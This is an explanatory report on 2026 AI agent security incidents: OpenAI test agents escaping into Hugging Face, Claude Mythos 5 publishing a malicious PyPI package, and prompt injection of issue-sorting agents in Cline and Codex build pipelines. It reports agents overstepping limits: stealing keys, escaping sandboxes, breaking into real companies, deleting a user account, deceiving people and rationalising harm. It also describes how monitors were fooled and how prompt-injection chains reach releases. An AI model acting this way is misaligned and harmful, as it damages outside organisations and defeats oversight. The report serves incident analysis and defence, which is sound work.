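At Hugging Face, the agents reached a build system in a more ordinary way. On 11 July they found a private key for the company's code repositories among its production credentials. Two days later they used a recovered key to change a private repository and open a draft pull request, which is a request for a project's maintainers to accept a change that its author has marked as unfinished.

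The pull request started a job on Hugging Face's build system that ran code the agents had written to send a signal over the network. Someone, whom OpenAI does not identify, then closed the pull request and deleted its branch. Nobody merged the change into the main code, released it or put it into production.

Where the build system tests a change before anyone has reviewed it, permission to propose a change is also permission to run code on a build machine. Review still protects the main code and the release, because a reviewer can refuse the change. What the code can do during the test depends on the tokens the job holds, the addresses it can contact and the files it shares with later jobs. OpenAI does not describe what this job could reach, although a signal that got through would at least have shown that the build machine could contact the outside.

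The agents had stolen write access to the repository, so the episode shows less about what a complete stranger could do. Build systems often give more permissions to jobs started by people who can write to the repository than to jobs started by outsiders, and someone with a stolen key gets those extra permissions.

According to IT Brew, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its supply-chain packages or with public models and datasets. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of a change that remained a draft. The build job still ran, and requiring human approval for every merge would not have stopped it.

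### Containment after 19 July

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled the message repositories and deleted the agents' administrator accounts. They also shut down six containers that agents had created, and blocked the route agents had used to steal the signing key and a route they had used to gain control of the cluster. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. A rebuild takes a lot of work, but a cluster administrator can leave changes almost anywhere, and responders can rarely be sure they have found them all.

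OpenAI also restricted the cluster's network connections. At first it denied research workloads all outbound access. It greatly reduced their access to WebCache and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it, which left the workloads with no server that would accept the forged tokens.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still running with little traffic. On 25 July, OpenAI had also halted all training and use of the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion and of models derived from it.

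### The new design

OpenAI announced stricter rules for its research systems on 18 August and gave more detail in its technical report eight days later. As Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Concern about Astra's hacking ability was another reason. Even so, most parts of the design correspond to something that went wrong in July. OpenAI now assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, and tries to keep them from getting further.

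Code written by a model must now run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A kernel flaw like the one agents used on 19 July would give them control of the virtual machine, but they would need another flaw to reach the physical machine that other workloads share. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the requirement for stronger isolation also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. This addition matters because the container that agents broke out of on 19 July belonged to the package server. But the escapes of 9 July showed that a virtual machine alone would not have been enough.

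The new design also has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. If an agent finds a mistake in one layer, the other should still stop it. On 9 July, the existing controls blocked an agent's own connection but not the connections that Artifactory made for it. A second layer with the same exception would not have stopped them either. OpenAI's new ban on indirect internet access for high-risk workloads therefore matters more than the number of layers. These workloads may use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet content.

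OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out. This addresses Artifactory's unintended roles as a relay, a message board and a source of substituted images. OpenAI has also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that a program always holds, whether or not its current job needs them. Fewer standing privileges would probably have reduced the number of secrets that agents could read on 19 July.

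Workloads, and any services they compromise, should also be unable to change their own network limits or open new connections to the outside. The load balancers of 19 July are the obvious reason for this rule. An agent that can change the rules against internet access effectively has internet access, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara.

None of these measures would make a machine check that an image's contents match its name. If agents replaced an image on one of the remaining services, other machines might still run the replacement, although its code could reach fewer systems from there.

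The plan relies on monitoring to catch what gets past these barriers. Automated monitors examine the models' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

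According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since no such monitors were running on those tests. But OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, so their ability to catch that incident is weak evidence of how they will handle a new one.

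### September's incident and the return to training

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions through a gap in its filtering of domain-name lookups and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

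The assumption about internet access was wrong, even though the environment already had part of the new design. The agent's ordinary web access went to a stored copy of the web, and a proxy blocked its direct request to the chatbot. But the service that looked up domain names could reach the internet on the agent's behalf, as Artifactory had done in July. Operators tend to think of name lookup as part of the network itself, so they can easily leave it off a list of services to restrict. As before, the agent looked elsewhere because its search tool had returned unrelated results.

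The assumption about monitoring was more accurate, because an alert did reach a human reviewer. But the run did not stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August.

OpenAI afterwards added blocking controls at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access. It had also promised two independent layers in August, so evidently neither covered this route in this environment. It also restricted lookups to a permitted list, a fail-safe default. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. That is true of the network controls, but the consequences were much smaller than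 in July, since OpenAI has not reported that this agent took over any system.

OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes its new offline training environments and how it had its strongest models try to break out of them.

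Those agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and configuration mistakes in services that OpenAI runs. These let them escape sandboxes, including hardened virtual machines, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. Finding such flaws is the purpose of a test like this, but the main failures of July all reappeared in an environment designed to prevent them. OpenAI says it made the necessary repairs before it resumed training.

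The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests found no easy way onto the internet that would also have escaped the company's monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort or routes that the monitors would notice. If the monitors notice a route, containment still depends on somebody stopping the run in time, which OpenAI's staff did not do in September. The company says it has since improved its shutdown systems.

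One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the error since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But the project had not yet released a version with the fix, so people who installed the published version still got the flawed code. The project released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the problem.

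On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

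## Claude's malicious package on PyPI during a test

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own security tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into an outside organisation. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. Nobody had given the model an account on PyPI or permission to publish there.

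### An open path to the internet

All three cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a flag from a target machine, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests the security of AI models, built the exercises. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran the models without their usual filters against hacking requests. Each model's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but put no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Some machines could in fact reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about it until July.

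The Claude models reached the internet through what Anthropic calls "an open path", whereas OpenAI's agents had needed an unknown flaw in a package server. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* adds that the Claude models then got into the organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Some models had an easier route to the internet than others. One worked in a container with a direct connection. Mythos 5 found login details inside the exercise that gave it internet access, and another model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. Using found login details and taking over target machines are normal in this kind of exercise, so a model could reach the internet by doing its assigned task. Better patching would have made no difference. Before the first run, somebody needed to try opening an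 outside website from every machine in the exercise, including the targets.

### A package name that nobody had claimed

In the exercise, Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. It found setup instructions for new developers that included installing a Python package from PyPI, but no package by that name existed. The instructions also indicated that one of the company's simulated users would install the package periodically, so if the model published its own code under that name, the target would run it. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible that they did.

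Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, identifies the package as "mlflow-ui". MLflow is a popular machine-learning tool, so the name looks like that of an ordinary add-on.

An unregistered package name in a set of instructions is a weakness even if every machine involved is secure. Whoever registers the name first controls what people install when they follow the instructions. Real instructions can contain such names because the writer misremembered one, or because the package exists only on the company's internal server. A company can register the name itself as a precaution, or let its machines install only packages from an approved list.

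Public registries make this easy because they exist to let strangers share code without asking permission. Anyone who can open a PyPI account can claim an unused package name and publish under it, so an agent with a working internet connection can publish without being granted access by its operator. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, who says that safety is increasingly a matter of governing what authorities agents possess. That is good advice, but a list of every account and token given to Mythos 5 would not have included the authority to publish on PyPI, which came with the internet connection. A proxy that only downloads packages would have supplied the exercise with Python libraries and left the model no obvious way to publish one.

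PyPI tries to keep out automated sign-ups, requires an email address, and rejects addresses from some disposable providers. Getting past these obstacles took most of the run. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within about 70 actions (an action is one command or request) but published nothing until about action 1,400. It tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Such obstacles deter people who want thousands of accounts cheaply, but they are much weaker against an agent that needs only one account and can spend hours getting it.

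### Fifteen systems ran the package

The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to see whether they do anything harmful. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour.

One of the scanners exposed its owner's credentials to the package while installing it, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the victim as a security company that installs Python packages automatically to check them for malware. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though it was checking them for malware. A machine that runs untrusted code should hold no credentials that work anywhere else. Anthropic reports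 no similar leak from the other 14 systems, so most of these companies may have followed that rule.

Mythos 5 had no information that this company existed. Unlike someone who breaks into a server, someone who publishes a package can't choose which machines run it. The model could reach every machine that would install an unfamiliar package from PyPI during that hour, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have listed those machines in advance.

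Nobody stopped the run. It ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

### The search through the transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

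Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which could not find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and downloaded user data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account. In the remaining run, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

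The July count was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates to January 2026, months before the others. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring, though Anthropic relied on its own model to judge the flagged transcripts.

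In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it another machine's network address. The model tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. The model left the exercise by the same route that the research model used in April or later, so the gap seems to have stayed open for at least two months.

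As at OpenAI, agents looked elsewhere when they could not complete their assigned task. Anthropic tested one simple remedy by replaying the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible and the model gave a valid explanation. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Agents seem to need a working way to stop as well as limits on what they can access.

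### What the model made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment means that a model behaves as its makers intend.) It argued that the models had believed what the prompt told them. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not prove that anything was wrong. None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the research model stopped once it knew that its target was real.

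The same disclosure complicates this view. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet, and reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on the software supply chain. It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, which were genuine, and took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. Later, when scanners installed the package, it decided that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

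By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found two alignment faults: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is strong. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding history, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, but something about being mid-task kept it from doing so.

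Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero. The model was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the answer.

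### Replays and simulations

To test whether these beliefs affected the model's actions, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from chosen points. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays regardless of the evidence.

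The only change that worked was a line Anthropic added saying plainly that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, the model never went ahead with its original upload, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

An instruction to stay within scope also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since then. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

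For part of the assessment, Anthropic built new simulations, separate from replays of the real run, of a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, such as publishing a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

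These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary tests, because another AI system ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had also described the environment as fake in some way, which was true. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, and it suggests that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly.

The closest estimate of how often the real incident would repeat comes from replaying a single turn, starting where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model went ahead in about 77% of replays. The earlier experiment started at the same point but found a rate of 45%, which shows how much these figures depend on what the researchers count as going ahead. At either rate, the decision to publish was not unusual. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, looks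 more unusual, since that model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that moment.

Anthropic has since added the misconfigured exercise to its standard pre-release tests. The safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on how prone the model is to publishing harmful content to public package registries, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

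The July verdict still explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet. If the network had been closed, the model could have reasoned just as badly without harming anyone outside, and Anthropic still says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The model's prompt also contained a false statement, which gave it some reason to doubt what it saw. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

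But the open connection does not explain why the model spent hours trying to get an account on a registry it had suspected was real. An honest mistake should become less likely as the evidence against it grows, and in the replays the evidence changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. It did abandon the original upload when told plainly that the internet was real, so it was not wholly indifferent to harm. It seems to have kept going until it was certain the internet was real, when it should not have published malware unless it was certain the internet was simulated. Nor can an accidental connection explain what the same model did in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it used fake identities there to submit malicious code.

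A training decision may have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it much more usable and its test scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

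Outsiders can check part of this account because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic has also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR's October and November reports on Anthropic covered other subjects. The October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The November report measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

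### New rules for tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who run its models without the usual filters to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
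- Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved.
- The prompt should state which systems and actions are in scope. It should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person.

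If an exercise needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

The rule on phrasing corrects an obvious fault in the original prompt, but the replays suggest that a prompt alone is a weak safeguard. The effect of a reminder had more than halved after three turns, and the PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions.

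Monitoring can also fail when the monitor reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's new monitors also read its models' reasoning, so they may have the same problem. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them after it knew about the incidents. A network block doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about its surroundings or on a monitor's judgement.

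## Issue-sorting agents with a path to the release: Cline and Codex

At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents looked for ways out of a test without anyone telling them to. On GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, many software projects run an agent inside their build system and let it read messages from strangers, who can try to steer it. Two of these projects, Cline and OpenAI's Codex, are AI coding tools. In February 2026 somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline, and in November researchers described how someone could use the same kind of agent to reach the Codex release.

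### Why strangers can reach the agent

An issue is a bug report or request that somebody files on a project's public page. Large projects receive many issues, so maintainers increasingly have an agent do the first sorting. When somebody opens an issue, GitHub Actions starts a job that copies the issue's title and text into a prompt, and the agent chooses labels, looks for duplicates or writes a reply. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue and so attempt prompt injection.

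*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security company Aikido, describes how this becomes dangerous when the agent has tools that act on the repository and the job running it holds tokens. In the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the sorting agent could run only four commands, three of them for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. It could still leak secrets by writing a token into the public text of an issue. Daelman tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of his reporting it.

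The standard components for running Claude Code and Codex in GitHub Actions guard against this by default by ignoring anyone without write access to the repository. A single setting removes this restriction, and Daelman calls the Claude version of that setting "extremely dangerous". But an issue-sorting agent can hardly work without it, because outsiders file most of the issues it needs to sort. Cline and Codex both opened their agents to everyone, so their safety depended on what the agent could do once a stranger had taken control of it.

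### Cline's sorting job and its nightly release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant available as a code editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job that used Claude to sort issues. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job could read the repository, write to issues and run shell commands on the build machine. It could not change the source code and had no permission to publish.

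This permission let the agent run any program, although labeling an issue doesn't require a shell. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) describes testing the job in his own copy of the repository. Text in an issue's title made Claude run code of his choosing in every attempt. Rizwan concedes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

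This shell alone gave an attacker little, because the build machine existed only for the length of the job and the only secret directly within reach was a key for Anthropic's models. But an attacker could get further through the build cache. GitHub gave every job on a project's main branch access to the same cache, even if the job's instructions never mentioned caching, so a maintainer who read the sorting job's instructions would have seen no sign that it could affect a release. GitHub does not let a job overwrite files already in the cache, but Khan found that a change in November 2025 to how GitHub clears full caches had made this protection much easier to get round.

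Cline also published a test version every night, using a job that loaded its dependencies from the cache. Code planted in the cache by the sorting job would run in the nightly job, which had tokens for npm and for the two marketplaces that distribute the editor extension. The production release job didn't use the cache. Cline later told Khan that production releases had also needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure.

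Neither precaution protected the tokens. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, so the nightly token could also publish the production extension. npm does tie tokens to a package, but Cline released its nightly and production versions under the same package name. The maintainers had separated the two jobs but left both with the same publishing rights, so an approval step in one could not stop someone who had stolen a token from the other.

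### A token that survived the repair

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried three more times, once by writing to Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes.

Cline then began replacing its tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. When the maintainers checked npm's management page for their organisation, it listed no active tokens, because the exposed one did not appear there.

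Somebody appeared to have got in already. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job had failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering, possibly by someone using a tool he had released. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline on npm and on one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all earlier tokens. But the npm token still worked, which a simple test would have shown.

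At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent program, on the user's machine. StepSecurity, which monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the right token. StepSecurity put downloads in that time at roughly 4,000, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The article also quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

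Users were lucky in what the unknown publisher chose to add. The same token could have released a program that stole their passwords.

No one has proven that the publisher got the token through the sorting agent. Rizwan presents the agent as the cause and Khan calls it the most obvious path, but neither identifies an issue that contained the attack. The circumstances fit that explanation, since the nightly job held the token and had shown signs of tampering two weeks earlier. The agent had been removed eight days before 17 February, but that could not stop somebody who already had the token, just as deleting accounts at OpenAI had not stopped agents that held Artifactory's signing key.

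Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. When it replaces a credential, it now confirms that the old one has stopped working instead of trusting a dashboard. It also replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, in which npm issues a short-lived token to a named build job. A thief who saved such a token for a week could not have used it. Each new release also carries a provenance attestation, so users have reason to suspect a release without one.

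### From Codex's labels towards npm

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Its source code is public on GitHub, and developers download its npm package millions of times a month. Until OpenAI changed the workflow, each new issue started a job in which Codex read the title and text and suggested labels, and a second job applied them. Any GitHub user could trigger these jobs by opening an issue.

OpenAI had an earlier warning about the same job. In May, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used it as the main example of how a stranger's text can reach an agent's prompt. The paper lists the researchers' report to OpenAI as acknowledged, but not as accepted or fixed.

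On 11 November, two researchers at the security company Depi described a much longer chain. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, say that they found a way to "gain control over the publishing pipeline" of the official package. Their chain crosses four boundaries:

- From the text of an issue to the agent's commands. Codex treated part of a bug report as instructions.
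- From the agent's sandbox to the program that runs the job. This program held two tokens that were missing from the agent's own surroundings.
- From the labelling job to a build job with more permissions, by way of the build cache.
- From the build job to npm. Codex already used trusted publishing, so there was no stored npm token to steal. The plan was to create a fake release, and a maintainer's response to it would have started a job entitled to a short-lived publishing token.

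Depi demonstrated only the first two crossings. It ran commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, according to Antipov (2026) in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news report whose title means "The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent". Depi did not confirm that the chain would have ended in a malicious release of Codex.

Depi was right to stop before a real release, which would have endangered users, but it could have safely tested more on its own copy. OpenAI's public configuration ran the agent in a read-only sandbox, while Depi tested its escape only from a looser one that let the agent write files. The same escape may fail in the read-only sandbox. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in live build systems, warns that an attack's success depends on details such as what the sandbox exposes, which network connections it allows and what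 the job's token permits. In June 2026, GitHub also limited cache writing for jobs that strangers can start, which may have closed the third crossing, depending on the job's permissions.

Depi reported its findings through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies, and OpenAI corrected the configuration. It replaced the agent with a plain request to a language model that has no tools for running commands. A stranger may still be able to get an issue mislabelled, but would have no shell or sandbox from which to go further. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and had not completed its assessment by mid-November. Antipov reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the official package, so Codex users had nothing to fix.

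### How an agent with no publishing right can affect a release

The two chains have the same outline, although only Cline's ended in a release.

| | Cline | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The title of any new issue | The title and text of any new issue |
| Agent's permissions | Read the repository, write to issues, run shell commands | Run commands inside a sandbox that limited files, processes and network access |
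| Shared store | Build cache, open to every job on the main line of code | Build cache, reached with tokens taken from outside the sandbox |
| Privileged job | Nightly release | A build job with more permissions, then a job that npm accepts as a publisher |
| Publishing right | Stored npm token, valid until somebody revoked it | Short-lived token under trusted publishing |
| Result | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads; the agent's part in it is likely but unproven | Commands and token extraction in a test environment; no release |

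In both projects, the agent's own permissions did not let it publish a release. Checking those permissions answers only the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara. The maintainers also had to check whether the agent could change anything that a job with permission to publish would later run.

Cline's issue-sorting agent could reach the release through the cache. The nightly job was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, except that it received the instructions as stored code rather than as a request.

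Most of the links in this chain are permissions granted for a sensible reason. Strangers may file issues, build jobs may save files to speed up later ones, and a release job may publish. Giving the agent a shell was excessive, but even that looked harmless on a machine that GitHub discards after each job. The trouble came from adding an agent in December to a build system designed without one. Codex had a stronger barrier, because a stranger who controlled the agent still had to break out of a sandbox.

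Khan advises projects to build releases without a cache, which takes a few minutes longer. He also recommends removing the sorting agent's shell and file-writing tools, and publishing nightly versions under a separate package name with separate credentials. Each of these changes would have broken the attack chain against Cline at a different point. Building without a cache has the advantage of working no matter how the attacker got into the less privileged job.

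In May 2026 attackers compromised packages associated with TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that its build system had stolen its own publishing token "by way of a cache that everyone in the chain implicitly trusted". The explanation does not mention an AI agent. The malicious code affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and OpenAI replaced the certificates it uses to sign its apps.

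The attackers took TanStack's token at the moment the build system created it. Trusted publishing would have stopped the person who used Cline's token eight days after the agent was gone, but it does much less against someone whose code is already running in the job that receives the token. The last step of the Codex chain also relied on running code in such a job.

### How many projects are exposed

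Daelman reported in December 2025 that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, without naming them all. Aikido sells a scanner that detects the pattern, so it had an interest in finding many cases, but later academic work supports the claim that the problem is widespread.

Wang and colleagues built a program that traces text from issues, comments and proposed changes through a project's build instructions. They ran it on 13,392 sets of instructions that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. The program flagged 519 sets, and the researchers checked each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of all the sets scanned. In 86.5% of the exploitable sets, the stranger's text came from an issue. People had already publicly reported 153 of the cases, which remained unfixed.

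This count covers only the first part of the chain, because Wang and colleagues left out cache tampering and sandbox escapes. It does not show how many of the 496 could lead to a release. The 307 in which a stranger could influence commands or tools are closest to Cline's situation. Many of the others allow changes such as a wrong label or an unwanted comment.

Default settings seem to make a large difference. Anthropic's component for Claude Code appeared in 5,212 of the sets of instructions but in only 13 exploitable cases, about one in 400. GitHub's component for putting a question to a language model, which has no built-in check on who may trigger it, appeared in 795 sets and 393 exploitable cases, about half. People may also use the two components for different jobs, and some of the GitHub cases look like copies of one another. Of the 26 reports that maintainers answered, seven concerned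 a file named "summary.yml".

Most of the exploitable cases did not involve an agent with tools, because GitHub's component usually returns only text. In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from a later script that used the model's answer. Removing an agent's tools is therefore only part of the fix. The script that applies the labels should also accept only labels from a fixed list, as Wang and colleagues advise.

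They also suggest that projects give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This may not help much, because the model reads the same words either way. Daelman found that strangers could almost always make Claude leak a privileged token under the open setting, even when Claude fetched the text itself. Restricting the agent's commands therefore probably matters more than changing how the text reaches it.

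### How often people try it

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for attempted attacks in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run builds. One attack in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so its writer had evidently studied the project's build instructions.

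One of these attacks appeared in July 2026 in the Gemini CLI repository, where in 2025 Google had fixed the flaw that Daelman found. It looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicate issues to copy the job's token to a place where a later step could expose it.

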